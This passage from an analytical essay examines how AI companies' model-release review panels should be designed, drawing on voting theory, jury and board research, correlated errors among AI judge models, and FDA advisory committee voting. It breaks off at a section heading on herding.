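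Measuring *r* requires many judgments on questions with known answers, which researchers have recently collected for AI models that work as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the correct answer for each was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been. Five judges supplied 90% of the independent information that nine did.

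Other teams have found similar numbers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the judges' training or the style of their instructions did not remove their shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel still outperformed each of its members. But Kohli's panel did no better than its best single judge. A panel with strongly correlated errors can therefore still be worth having, but it provides less evidence than its size or a unanimous vote suggests.

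People seem to be more independent than these models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates their independence, because the study treated their majority answer as correct and so did not count mistakes that most of them shared. Members of a release panel also share an employer and a report, which the annotators did not, so the panel's correlation is likely to be higher.

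When the correlation between members' errors (*r*) is 0.1, expanding a panel from three members to nine raises the effective number of independent members from 2.5 to 5. At 0.3, the same expansion adds less than one. A company whose reviewers all rely on one report would therefore gain more from lowering the correlation, for example by having some reviewers work from an outside laboratory's tests, than from adding members. Choosing people with varied backgrounds may help less than it seems to. In Kohli's main test, models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.39, only slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same developer.

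### Why members prepare less in a larger group

Studying a long safety report takes effort, and the member who does it gets only part of the benefit. How well members prepare may therefore depend on the size of the committee, although this section has so far assumed that it doesn't. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) treats information in a committee as a public good. Everyone gains when one member learns something, so members collect less information than would be best for the group. Persico concludes that a good voting rule has to give members a reason to inform themselves as well as combine what they know.

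Members have less incentive to prepare as the group grows, because each vote is less likely to change the result. Under majority rule, a vote changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. Suppose a reviewer who studies the report is right 70% of the time, and one who doesn't votes at random and is right half the time. Suppose also that each reviewer values a correct decision as much as 100 hours of their own time, and that studying takes 4 hours. For a reviewer deciding alone, studying raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, so it is worth 20 hours. In a group of five where everyone else has studied, the others are tied 26% of the time, so studying is worth 5.3 hours, still more than the 4 hours it takes. In a group of nine, the others are tied 14% of the time, so studying is worth 2.7 hours, less than the time it takes.

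The nine members won't necessarily all stop studying. As some stop, the votes become more random, ties become more likely, and studying becomes worthwhile again. If everyone behaves alike, the group settles at the point where studying is worth exactly the 4 hours it takes.

| Members | Value of studying if everyone else studies | Chance that each member studies | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
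| 1 | 20 hours | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 8.4 hours | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 5.3 hours | 100% | 84% |
| 7 | 3.7 hours | 93% | 85% |
| 9 | 2.7 hours | 69% | 81% |

Accuracy peaks at seven members in this example. Beyond that size, an extra vote no longer makes up for the lost preparation. With 17 members, nobody would study at all, and the committee would do no better than a coin toss. The best size depends on the numbers assumed, and it would be larger if studying took less effort.

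Mukhopadhaya showed in 2003 that a larger jury can be less likely to reach the right verdict when its members must make an effort to inform themselves. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006) objected in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem* that this result depends on all jurors behaving alike. If some jurors prepare and the rest rely on them, accuracy rises with jury size up to a certain size and then stays level. A company could divide the work this way by assigning parts of the report to named reviewers. This would prevent the decline in accuracy, but adding members beyond that size would still not improve it.

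In *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, Gerardi and Yariv (2004) found that the best committee is limited in size even when members can talk before they decide. They also found that more accurate information can make the best committee either larger or smaller, so a company that improves its tests can't assume it needs fewer reviewers.

These models probably overstate the problem for release reviewers, who are paid to read the reports and may care about their reputations. But reviewers might feel less responsible for the outcome in a large group, which would make the problem worse. The models are most relevant to senior executives and outside directors, who have many demands on their time besides reading a safety report.

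### Experiments on groups of different sizes

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan had Princeton students solve a statistical puzzle about an urn and run a simulated central bank, both alone and in groups. They reported in the published version, *Are two heads better than one? Monetary policy by committee*, that groups made better decisions on average and were no slower, whether they decided by majority or unanimously. The groups' results did not match those of their average, median or best player, so discussion seems to have contributed something beyond a count of votes.

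Their second study, *Leadership in Groups*, compared groups of four and eight. According to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*, Morgan recruited 200 undergraduates who had taken at least one macroeconomics course. The groups of eight did only very slightly better than the groups of four. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

Correlated errors may explain why doubling the group helped so little. The students had similar training and faced the same simulated economy. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, going from four members to eight would raise the effective number of independent members only from 2.1 to 2.6. The experiments support having a few people on a release panel rather than one, but they give little reason to prefer eight to four. The finding that groups are no slower is harder to apply, because scheduling a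 meeting of eight executives can cause delays that the students didn't face.

In *Committees versus individuals*, an experiment at the London School of Economics, students played a similar game alone and in committees of five, and the committees again did better. Majority voting accounted for some of the improvement, but members also benefited significantly from sharing information and seeing how others voted. This suggests that five people who meet are likely to decide better than five who send in their votes separately, even though discussion makes their errors less independent.

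### Six jurors or twelve

Courts provide a larger body of evidence. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court decided that juries with fewer than twelve members were constitutional if they performed no differently, and researchers began comparing smaller juries with twelve-member ones. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies of six- and twelve-member juries, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors.

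Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice* summarises this and related research. Larger juries recall testimony more accurately, deliberate for longer and are more likely to include members of racial minorities. They fail to reach a verdict more often, but make fewer mistakes when they reach one. The finding about mistakes needs the most caution, because outsiders can rarely establish the correct verdict. Racial makeup is easier to measure. The National Center for State Courts (2022) cites a study by Munsterman and colleagues of 133 municipal court trials in California, in which eight-person juries were more than twice as likely as twelve-person juries to have at most one Black member.

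That last advantage depends on courts choosing jurors at random. If one person in ten in the pool has a certain background, a random group of three includes at least one such person 27% of the time, and a random group of nine 61% of the time. But a company selects its reviewers deliberately, so if it needs a biologist, it can appoint one to a panel of three. A larger panel is more useful when the company doesn't know in advance which expertise it will need, such as when a model has a capability that nobody expected.

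The finding on memory is also relevant, because a Safeguards Report can contain dozens of separate results, and nine readers are more likely than three to remember the awkward one. But larger committees also deadlock more often, which delays a release or lets it through, depending on the default.

### One committee or several small groups

A company could also use extra reviewers to form more groups instead of one bigger one. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this approach with 5,180 people in an auditorium. Working alone, each person first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The average of all these answers had an error 52% lower than the individual estimates. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions for one minute each and agreed on an answer. The average of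 280 groups' answers was 49% more accurate than the average of the initial answers. Even the average of four groups' answers, from twenty people in all, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

When asked how they had reached agreement, groups most often said they had shared arguments and reasoned together, Delaware Public Media reported. The groups did not talk to each other, so a mistake in one did not spread to the rest.

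A company with nine reviewers could similarly split them into three groups of three. Each group would discuss the evidence and agree on a probability of serious harm, and the company would compare the average of the three estimates with the threshold from its cost rule. This would take little effort, and a wide gap between the estimates would be a useful warning. However, the benefit might be much smaller than in the auditorium. Navajas and colleagues tested groups of five on trivia, where people know different facts, whereas three groups that read the same misleading report would probably make the same mistake. The method would suit a release decision better if each group also had some evidence of its own, such as a separate set of tests.

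### Company boards

Corporate boards, like release panels, make important decisions under uncertainty, and economists have long studied board size. Yermack (1994) examined 792 large US companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with larger boards tended to have lower market values, after allowing for company size and industry. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards: Does one size fit all?*, found a U-shaped relationship, in which companies with very small or very large boards had the highest values. They also found that complex companies, which need more advice, have larger boards. Because companies choose boards to suit their circumstances, these studies don't show how adding two directors would affect a given company.

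Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, studied how much company results vary rather than how good they are. Companies with larger boards had steadier share returns and profits. They also spent less on research and development, made fewer acquisitions, and restructured less often. Cheng argues that a larger board needs more compromise to agree, so its decisions are less extreme. The evidence is again a correlation, and steady companies might instead prefer large boards.

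If the explanation is right, a release panel of nine would make fewer extreme decisions than a panel of three. The natural compromise between releasing a model and holding it back is to release it with conditions, so the larger panel would probably do so more often. This would be an improvement if the smaller panel tended to approve models too hastily or block them too readily. But if a model's weights are too dangerous to publish, no conditions on publication will keep them from people who would misuse them, and a panel that settles on conditions because its members disagree will have released a model it should have held back.

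## What do vetoes, unanimity rules and overrides do to the two errors?

A company can change how it combines its reviewers' votes without adding reviewers. It can require approval from all of them, a majority, or just one. A stricter rule lets through fewer unsafe models but also holds back more safe ones. Whether a stricter rule is better depends on how accurate the reviewers are, what share of models are unsafe, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

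### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz set out the basic theory in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985). They assumed that anyone who judges projects will sometimes reject a good one and sometimes accept a bad one, and they compared two ways of arranging the judges. In a hierarchy, such as a bureaucracy, a project passes from one level to the next and goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, such as a market, each judge can accept a project alone, and a project that one judge rejects goes on to another. An inventor turned away by one firm can try another, but a single bureau's refusal is final. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy.

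Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all *n* members judge every project and a project goes ahead if at least *k* approve. A hierarchy applies the same test as a committee with *k* = *n*, and a polyarchy applies the same test as one with *k* = 1.

Anthropic's rule that two executives must both approve a release works like a two-level hierarchy. At OpenAI, leadership and the Safety and Security Committee form a hierarchy to the extent that the committee uses its power to halt releases. The Safety Advisory Group is not a level in this hierarchy, because leadership can release a model without the group's approval.

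### Three reviewers and three rules

Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently. Each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If all three must approve, an unsafe model is released with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A safe model is released with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the committee wrongly holds back 27.1% of safe models.

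| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one can approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A majority vote produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Each of the two extreme rules nearly eliminates one error but greatly increases the other.

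If 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, moving from majority rule to unanimity prevents about 10 wrongful releases and causes about 219 more wrongful holds. Unanimity is better than majority rule only when a wrongful release is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful hold. Letting any one reviewer approve a release is better than majority rule only when a wrongful release is less than about two-thirds as bad as a wrongful hold, which is hard to imagine for a dangerous model.

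The example in the first section suggests what that ratio might be. In that example, an unsafe model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing $200 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If waiting loses $1 billion of benefit, a wrongful release has an expected net cost of $9 billion and a wrongful hold costs $1 billion. The ratio is then 9, so the majority rule is better. Unanimity is better if waiting loses less than about $420 million.

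The general condition follows from Sah and Stiglitz's model. Let *u* and *s* be the shares of unsafe and safe models, *R* the cost of a wrongful release and *H* the cost of a wrongful hold. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer approves a safe model and *b* the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe one. Raising the number of required approvals from *k* − 1 to *k* is worthwhile when

*(u × R) / (s × H) > (a/b)^(k − 1) × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(n − k + 1)*

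The left side measures how much is at stake in unsafe models compared with safe ones, and the right side how strongly *k* − 1 approvals out of *n* indicate that a model is safe.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that a committee facing a worse set of projects should require more approvals. With the three reviewers above, if half of all models were unsafe, unanimity would be better if a wrongful release were at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful hold. If one in a hundred were unsafe, a wrongful release would have to be about 250 times as bad. A company whose models become more dangerous each year therefore has a reason to require more approvals, even if its reviewers stay the same.

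The theory also suggests that vetoes become less useful as reviewers improve. When reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the best rule moves closer to a majority as they become more accurate. If one model in ten is unsafe and three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, requiring all three to approve a release is the best rule only if releasing an unsafe model is more than 36 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If the reviewers are each right 90% of the time, it must be more than 81 times as bad.

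Sah and Stiglitz also found that the best number of required approvals rises with committee size, but by less than one for each added member. Giving every member a veto raises the number faster, by one for each added member. With nine reviewers like those in the table, this rule would hold back 61% of safe models.

Reviewing in sequence saves effort because a model that fails at one level never reaches the next. But most models in this example are safe and reach the top level, so a three-level hierarchy still averages 2.6 reviews per model, compared with three for a committee. The hierarchy is also slower because each level waits for the one below, and Sah and Stiglitz noted that delay can be a serious disadvantage when competitors are racing.

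### How far the arithmetic carries over

The 0.8% figure assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all reach the same conclusion on 30% of models because they rely on the same report, and judge the rest independently. Unanimity then releases 6.6% of unsafe models, about eight times as many. The shared report doesn't change which rule is better, because the rules give different results only when reviewers disagree. Unanimity still becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of 23.

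Reviewers may also change their standards in response to the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, each judge accepts a project whose apparent value exceeds some minimum, and chooses that minimum knowing what the others do. Judges in a hierarchy set it lower because someone else checks the same project. Judges in a polyarchy are stricter because nobody will recheck what they accept, and because others have already turned down some of the projects they see.

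Three people with vetoes could therefore each become more willing to approve. If each approved 95% of safe models and 35% of unsafe ones, unanimity would release 4.3% of unsafe models, rather than 0.8%, and hold back 14% of safe ones. This change in standards can also change which structure is better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. In an example where judges chose their own standards, Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy did better when fewer than half the projects were good.

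Evidence from investors supports the basic trade-off. In *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (2012), Felipe Csaszar studied more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that needed more agreement among their managers bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. Fund managers can tell fairly soon from stock prices whether they were right. A company may never learn that it wrongly held back a model, so it has less chance to correct a rule that is too strict.

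Venture capitalists appear to choose their voting rules according to what they could gain or lose. *Catching Outliers*, by Andrey Malenko, Ramana Nanda and colleagues, found that many firms let one enthusiastic partner back a very young company, while the same partners use a majority or unanimous vote for later-stage investments. Early investors can lose only the money they invest but might gain a hundred times as much, so missing a good company is the worse mistake. When a dangerous AI model is released, the possible loss can far exceed the gain, so the same reasoning would favour letting a single reviewer block the release.

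### Why a reviewer might ignore their own doubts

The calculations in the table assume that reviewers vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule can give people a reason not to, even when they all want the right result. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. If all three reviewers must approve a release, one reviewer's "no" is pivotal only when the other two vote yes. A reviewer with doubts should therefore ask how likely the model is to be unsafe given those doubts and two approvals from colleagues.

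In the example, a reviewer who finds a model worrying and knows nothing else should put the chance that it is unsafe at 47%. If both colleagues have approved the model, that chance falls to 4%. When releasing an unsafe model is 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one, holding a model back is right only if it is more than 10% likely to be unsafe, so the doubter should approve it. The doubter has reason to give way whenever this ratio is below 23, which is also when majority rule would have been better.

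But if every reviewer with doubts approved, the approvals would carry no information, and each reviewer would again have reason to act on their doubts. The reviewers settle between these extremes, at the approval rate that leaves a doubter equally well off voting either way. With a cost ratio of 9, each of three doubters approves about 15% of the time, and each of nine doubters about 68% of the time.

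| Rule | Reviewers | Errors if they vote their own judgment | Errors if they vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve to release | 3 | 0.8% of unsafe models released, 27% of safe ones held | 3.4% released, 23% held |
| All must approve to release | 9 | Almost none released, 61% held | 7.2% released, 25% held |
| All must object to block | 3 | 49% released, 0.1% held | 34% released, 7% held |

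When members vote strategically, a committee of nine with vetoes makes about twice as many wrongful releases as a committee of three, because each doubter gives more weight to the approvals of eight colleagues than to those of two. Similarly, in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, juries could convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

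The effect reverses when unanimity is needed to block a release. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe can then change the outcome only if the other two object. This reviewer should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 2% based on their own evidence alone, but at 61% if the other two object. The reviewer therefore has a reason to object too, which leads to fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful holds. In both cases, strategic voting partly offsets the rule's bias.

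Real reviewers probably do not reason so exactly. They would need to know how accurate their colleagues are and trust them to weigh the two errors the same way. A safety officer might also care about having personally approved a harmful model, whatever the others did. But it seems quite likely that a lone doubter would follow a milder form of this reasoning and conclude that two capable colleagues are probably right.

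### Talking before the vote

The simplest reply is that committees talk. If a member explains a doubt, the others can take it into account without having to guess at it from the votes. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) reports that Coughlan added a straw poll before the vote and found that members reveal their information truthfully if and only if their preferences are close enough.

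Gerardi and Yariv proved that once members can talk, whatever form the discussion takes, every rule between the two unanimity rules makes the same set of outcomes possible. On a committee of eight, for example, the same outcomes would be possible whether release needed three approvals or six. This is because the members can discuss the evidence, agree on a decision and all vote for it, and no single member can then change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity, one member can still change the result, so fewer outcomes are possible.

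An example in their paper shows how differing preferences can discourage honest reporting. Four jurors each receive a clue that is right three times out of four. Two jurors would convict if the chance of guilt were above 40%, and two only if it were above 60%. When two of the four clues point to guilt, the chance is 50%, and the jurors disagree even though they share all the evidence. A juror who expects this disagreement has a reason to distort what they report. Members of a release panel who weigh delay and harm differently would have the same reason.

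The equivalence result also covers only which outcomes are possible, so a committee might still reach different outcomes under different rules. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way after the discussion. A member who expects seven colleagues to approve loses nothing by approving too, but real members may want to record a dissent.

Other models suggest that vetoes can make discussion worse. In work by Austen-Smith and Feddersen that Gerardi and Yariv summarise, members of a three-person committee shared more information and made fewer mistakes under majority rule than under unanimity. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen's conclusion that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought." A member with a veto can block the release without persuading anyone, so colleagues who fear that veto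 may be reluctant to mention a worrying result they think is minor.

Experiments support parts of both accounts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) asked subjects in groups of three or six to make a jury-like decision. Under unanimity, many subjects voted to convict against their own evidence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the theory's main conclusion. Gerardi and Yariv report that subjects revealed much but not all of their information in the discussions. Goeree and Yariv (2011) let subjects talk freely and found that most of the differences between voting rules disappeared. The differences can return when people must give something up to talk.

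If a release panel discusses the evidence properly, the exact number of votes required will probably matter less than the three-reviewer table implies. This doesn't apply to a rule that lets one member block a release alone.

### When any one actor can release

Sometimes nobody has a veto, because several people or companies can each take the same step independently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Suppose several actors all want to do good, and each acts if they estimate that the action would be beneficial. A harmful action will then happen if even one of them overestimates its value enough to act. The more actors there are, the more likely somebody is to make that mistake, even if everyone is careful.

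If five companies could each publish the weights of a similarly dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish. With ten companies, the chance is 89%. The companies make the errors of a polyarchy, although none of them designed the structure or can change it alone. To bring the risk with five companies down to 20%, each would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 4%.

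Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position lean towards what the group would decide. They could do this by consulting one another, following a common rule, or treating others' restraint as evidence. If four competent rivals have all declined to publish a similar model, a developer should suspect that it has missed something. Sah and Stiglitz's judges became stricter in a polyarchy partly for this reason.

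Assuming that companies err independently probably overstates the danger, since rivals run similar tests and make some of the same mistakes. Rivals may also hold back for commercial reasons, which would make their restraint weak evidence about safety. But competition could make the problem worse. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards in some circumstances after a rival releases a comparable model, so one company's misjudgment can lower the standard for others.

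The curse also applies to blocking a release. If any of ten people can veto a release and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, the model will be blocked 65% of the time. A person with a veto has the same reason to consider what colleagues think before using it.

### Silence, ties and deadlines

A committee of three reviewers can give each member a veto in two ways. It can hold a model until all three approve, or release it unless one objects. Sah and Stiglitz noted in 1985 that such pairs of rules give identical results if coordination costs nothing. In practice, a reviewer is sometimes ill, too busy or undecided. If the other two approve, the first rule then holds the model and the second releases it.

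Suppose that each of the three reviewers in the table fails to respond 20% of the time. If release requires three approvals, the company releases 0.4% of unsafe models and holds back 63% of safe ones. If release requires only that nobody objects, it releases 4.7% of unsafe models and holds back 22% of safe ones. Every reviewer has a veto under both rules, but the company releases more than ten times as many unsafe models when it treats silence as consent. So it matters whether OpenAI's SSC has to approve each release or can only stop one.

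Deadlines can also make release the default. If a reviewer has until Friday to object and the test results arrive on Thursday night, the reviewer's silence is weak evidence of approval. A company that releases models unless someone objects could start the review period only when reviewers have the complete report, and require each of them to confirm that they have read it.

A deadlock can also lead to a third outcome. In 49 US states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit (Povilonis, 2026). If the jury hangs, neither side wins by default, and prosecutors can usually try the case again. The equivalent for AI models would be to require strong agreement both to release a model and to shelve it, with more testing if the committee reaches neither. The analogy is imperfect because a prosecutor loses little while a defendant awaits a second trial, whereas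 a company loses revenue every week that a model waits. Executives would probably press for a rule that ends the deadlock in favour of release.

### What an advisory "no" is worth

An override lets a leader release a model that the reviewers have rejected. In the three-reviewer example, a majority panel that considers a thousand models rejects about 90 unsafe ones and 25 safe ones, so 78% of its rejections are correct. If the leader overrode a quarter of these rejections at random, wrongful releases would rise from about 10 to 33, while wrongful holds would fall only from 25 to 19.

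A leader with good judgment would do better than that, but needs strong evidence to justify an override. Suppose the panel rejects a model, and a leader who is as accurate as any reviewer thinks it is safe. The chance that it is unsafe is still 44%. If releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, release is right only when that chance is below 10%. A leader should therefore rarely overrule the panel just because they read the same report differently. New information is a better reason, such as engineers having fixed the fault since the vote.

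The leader also needs to know how the panel split. After a two-to-one vote against release, the chance that the model is unsafe is 61%, and after a unanimous rejection it is 98%. A recommendation without the vote count leaves out this difference, and the SAG's chair does not have to report a dissent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, and OpenAI received a C+ for its safety framework. The index criticized companies' frameworks more broadly for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking clear decision authority. It also found several leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. If leaders can override the SAG's objections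 whenever following them becomes expensive, the group's advice constrains them least when commercial pressure is greatest.

This argument is strong, but removing the override alone would not make the SAG independent. The power to block a release would pass from the chief executive to the group's chair, whom leadership appoints. Members who now object freely, knowing that someone else will decide, might also hesitate if their objection alone would stop a major product.

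A one-way override would be a compromise in which the leader could hold back a model that the panel approved but could not release one that it rejected. If the leader is as accurate as each reviewer and judges independently, this releases 2.1% of unsafe models and holds back 12.5% of safe ones. It is better than the panel's decision alone if a wrongful release does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a wrongful hold. For unanimity among three reviewers to be better, the ratio must be above 23.

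### The case for one accountable decider

Some critics of committees would put a single person in charge. A sole decider is always pivotal, so they have no reason to decide against their own evidence. They also get the full benefit of studying the report and cannot leave that work to colleagues. They can act quickly, correct a wrongful hold, and be held personally responsible for the result. The *AI Safety Index* partly supports this approach by asking Google DeepMind for an executive risk officer and clear decision-making authority. But it also says it is unclear which body at the company can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, so it seems to favor a named official who can resist the chief executive.

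In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) offer a simple model of why responsibility weakens when many people share it. They divide responsibility equally among the people in a chain and assume that each additional person makes successful coordination less likely. With six people and a 95% chance of successful coordination at each link, only about 13% of the original responsibility remains enforceable. They assume that 100% remains enforceable with a binding veto, so the model illustrates their argument but does not test it.

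Sahoo and colleagues oppose giving a veto to one individual, who might act from bias, political motives or the institution's self-interest. A single reviewer is also less accurate, and in the example wrongly releases 20% of unsafe models, about twice as many as a three-person panel deciding by majority. A company can keep much of the benefit of accountability by requiring one named executive to approve each release and explain the decision in writing, while giving a separate panel the power to stop it.

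### A veto that needs five votes out of eight

Sahoo and colleagues propose such a panel for universities that transfer research to outside organisations. Their main concern is military use. Their sample charter creates a committee of three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Each member has one vote, and it takes five votes to block a transfer. An AI company could use the same rule for its model releases.

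With eight independent members as accurate as the reviewers above, the committee would wrongly release 5.6% of unsafe models and wrongly hold only 0.04% of safe ones. Both rates are lower than for a majority of three, but the committee would still release a model on a four-to-four tie. If a tie blocked the release instead, wrongful releases would fall to 1.0% and wrongful holds would rise only to 0.5%. If one model in ten is unsafe, that change is worthwhile whenever a wrongful release is at least nine-tenths as harmful as a wrongful hold. Lowering the number of objections needed to block a release from four to three would be worthwhile only if a wrongful release were more than about 32 times as harmful as a wrongful hold.

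The results are much worse if only the three researchers can recognise a technical danger. Suppose each researcher still objects to 80% of unsafe models, but each of the other five members objects to only 40%. The committee would then release 53% of unsafe models, because even if all three researchers objected, they would need two more votes to block a release. If the three researchers decided alone by majority vote, they would release 10.4%. The other members may well notice harms that the researchers miss, and Sahoo and colleagues argue this about communities exposed to surveillance or military force. A company could allow for both kinds of knowledge by letting two of the three researchers block a release on technical grounds and keeping the five-vote rule for other objections.

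The default also differs from that of the review boards that oversee medical research on people, one of the precedents Sahoo and colleagues cite. Researchers cannot begin a study until such a board approves it, but under the sample charter, an undecided committee doesn't block the transfer. The charter allows 30 days for deliberation but doesn't specify whether the transfer must wait meanwhile. A veto on day 29 would be useless if the company had published the model's weights on day 2.

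Sahoo and colleagues also provide for appeals to a board with outside experts, which could reverse a veto for a procedural or factual error. This override is much narrower than the one OpenAI's leadership has. With eight independent members, more than 99% of five-vote vetoes would be correct, so the board would have very few wrongful holds to fix. But if it mistakenly reversed one correct veto in ten, wrongful releases would rise from 5.6% to about 15%. A board that could only send a case back to the committee for a new vote would avoid most of that risk, but the occasional safe model would be delayed longer.

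## Do members vote their own judgment or follow others?

Committee members sometimes vote against their own reading of the evidence. One reason, covered in the previous section, is that a vote affects the outcome only when it is pivotal. Another is herding, in which members go along with people they have already heard. They may do so because the others seem to know more, because disagreeing could hurt their reputation, or because a leader who controls their post wants a certain answer. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, hiding early votes stops members from copying them, but it doesn't protect members from a leader who sees how everyone voted afterwards.

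### How two votes can decide for nine

Following other members' votes can be rational even when no one fears the others. Suppose nine reviewers vote aloud, one after another, on whether to release a model. Before the review, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model is as bad as withholding a safe one, and each reviewer's own evidence is correct 70% of the time. The first two reviewers find evidence that the model is safe and vote to release it. The third finds evidence that it is unsafe.

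The two votes reveal two pieces of evidence for safety, and the third reviewer has one against. The chance that the model is safe is therefore

*(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 70%*

so the third reviewer should vote to release it too. The fourth knows that the third would have voted that way whatever they had found, so the third vote carries no information, and the fourth is in the same position as the third. So is everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. The result is nine votes for release that rest on two people's evidence.

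The table compares this procedure with one in which all nine reviewers vote at once. Its figures assume that reviewers follow their own evidence when the earlier votes leave them undecided.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 90% |
| The vote is unanimous | 58% | 4% |
| A unanimous vote is wrong | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

Voting in turn makes the committee somewhat less accurate, and it makes a unanimous vote a much weaker sign that the decision is right. In this example, a nine-to-nothing recommendation is wrong about one time in six, though an executive who received it would naturally treat it as nearly certain.

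The cascade starts because later reviewers hear votes without the evidence behind them. If the third reviewer described the warning sign instead of just voting, the fourth could take it into account.

One respected colleague can have a similar effect. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) ran an experiment in which committee members had private information and also heard an expert opinion more accurate than any one member's. They call such opinions a "double-edged sword". For example, if seven members are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time. If all seven instead defer to an expert who is right 70% of the time, each member votes more accurately, but the group's accuracy drops to 70%.

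### Drug panels before and after 2007

The best evidence on herding among real experts comes from advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a drug. In difficult cases, the FDA can convene a committee of mostly outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency makes the final decision. A standard committee has 11 members with four-year terms, and the FDA can add temporary members who know the disease or the drug (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*).

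Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA panels voted aloud in turn, often giving their reasons. The FDA then told them to vote simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. Members still state their votes publicly for the record afterwards. The agency worried about "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing. It was also under pressure over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn in 2004, and critics suspected that panels were too accommodating to drug companies.

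Urfalino and Costa compared 38 votes from before the change with 83 from after it. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, but with so few votes the difference could easily be due to chance. The share with a majority of at least 75% was nearly the same, at 69% before and 71% after. Urfalino and Costa concluded that experts mostly agree because the evidence points one way, and that some conformity adds to this. The transcripts contain a few examples of members openly conforming. In 2003, one member thought the right answer was "no" with caveats but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition that there was follow-up.

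They also found a problem that the FDA had barely mentioned. Members who voted aloud could attach conditions, and the chair often counted a conditional yes as a plain yes. In February 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx back on the market. Four of the 17 had said yes only at a lower dose, only for children, or with unspecified restrictions. Without those four votes, the panel would have voted 15 to 13 against. A release panel could avoid this confusion by voting separately on unconditional release and on release with conditions it has written down in advance.

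### How much of the agreement was herding?

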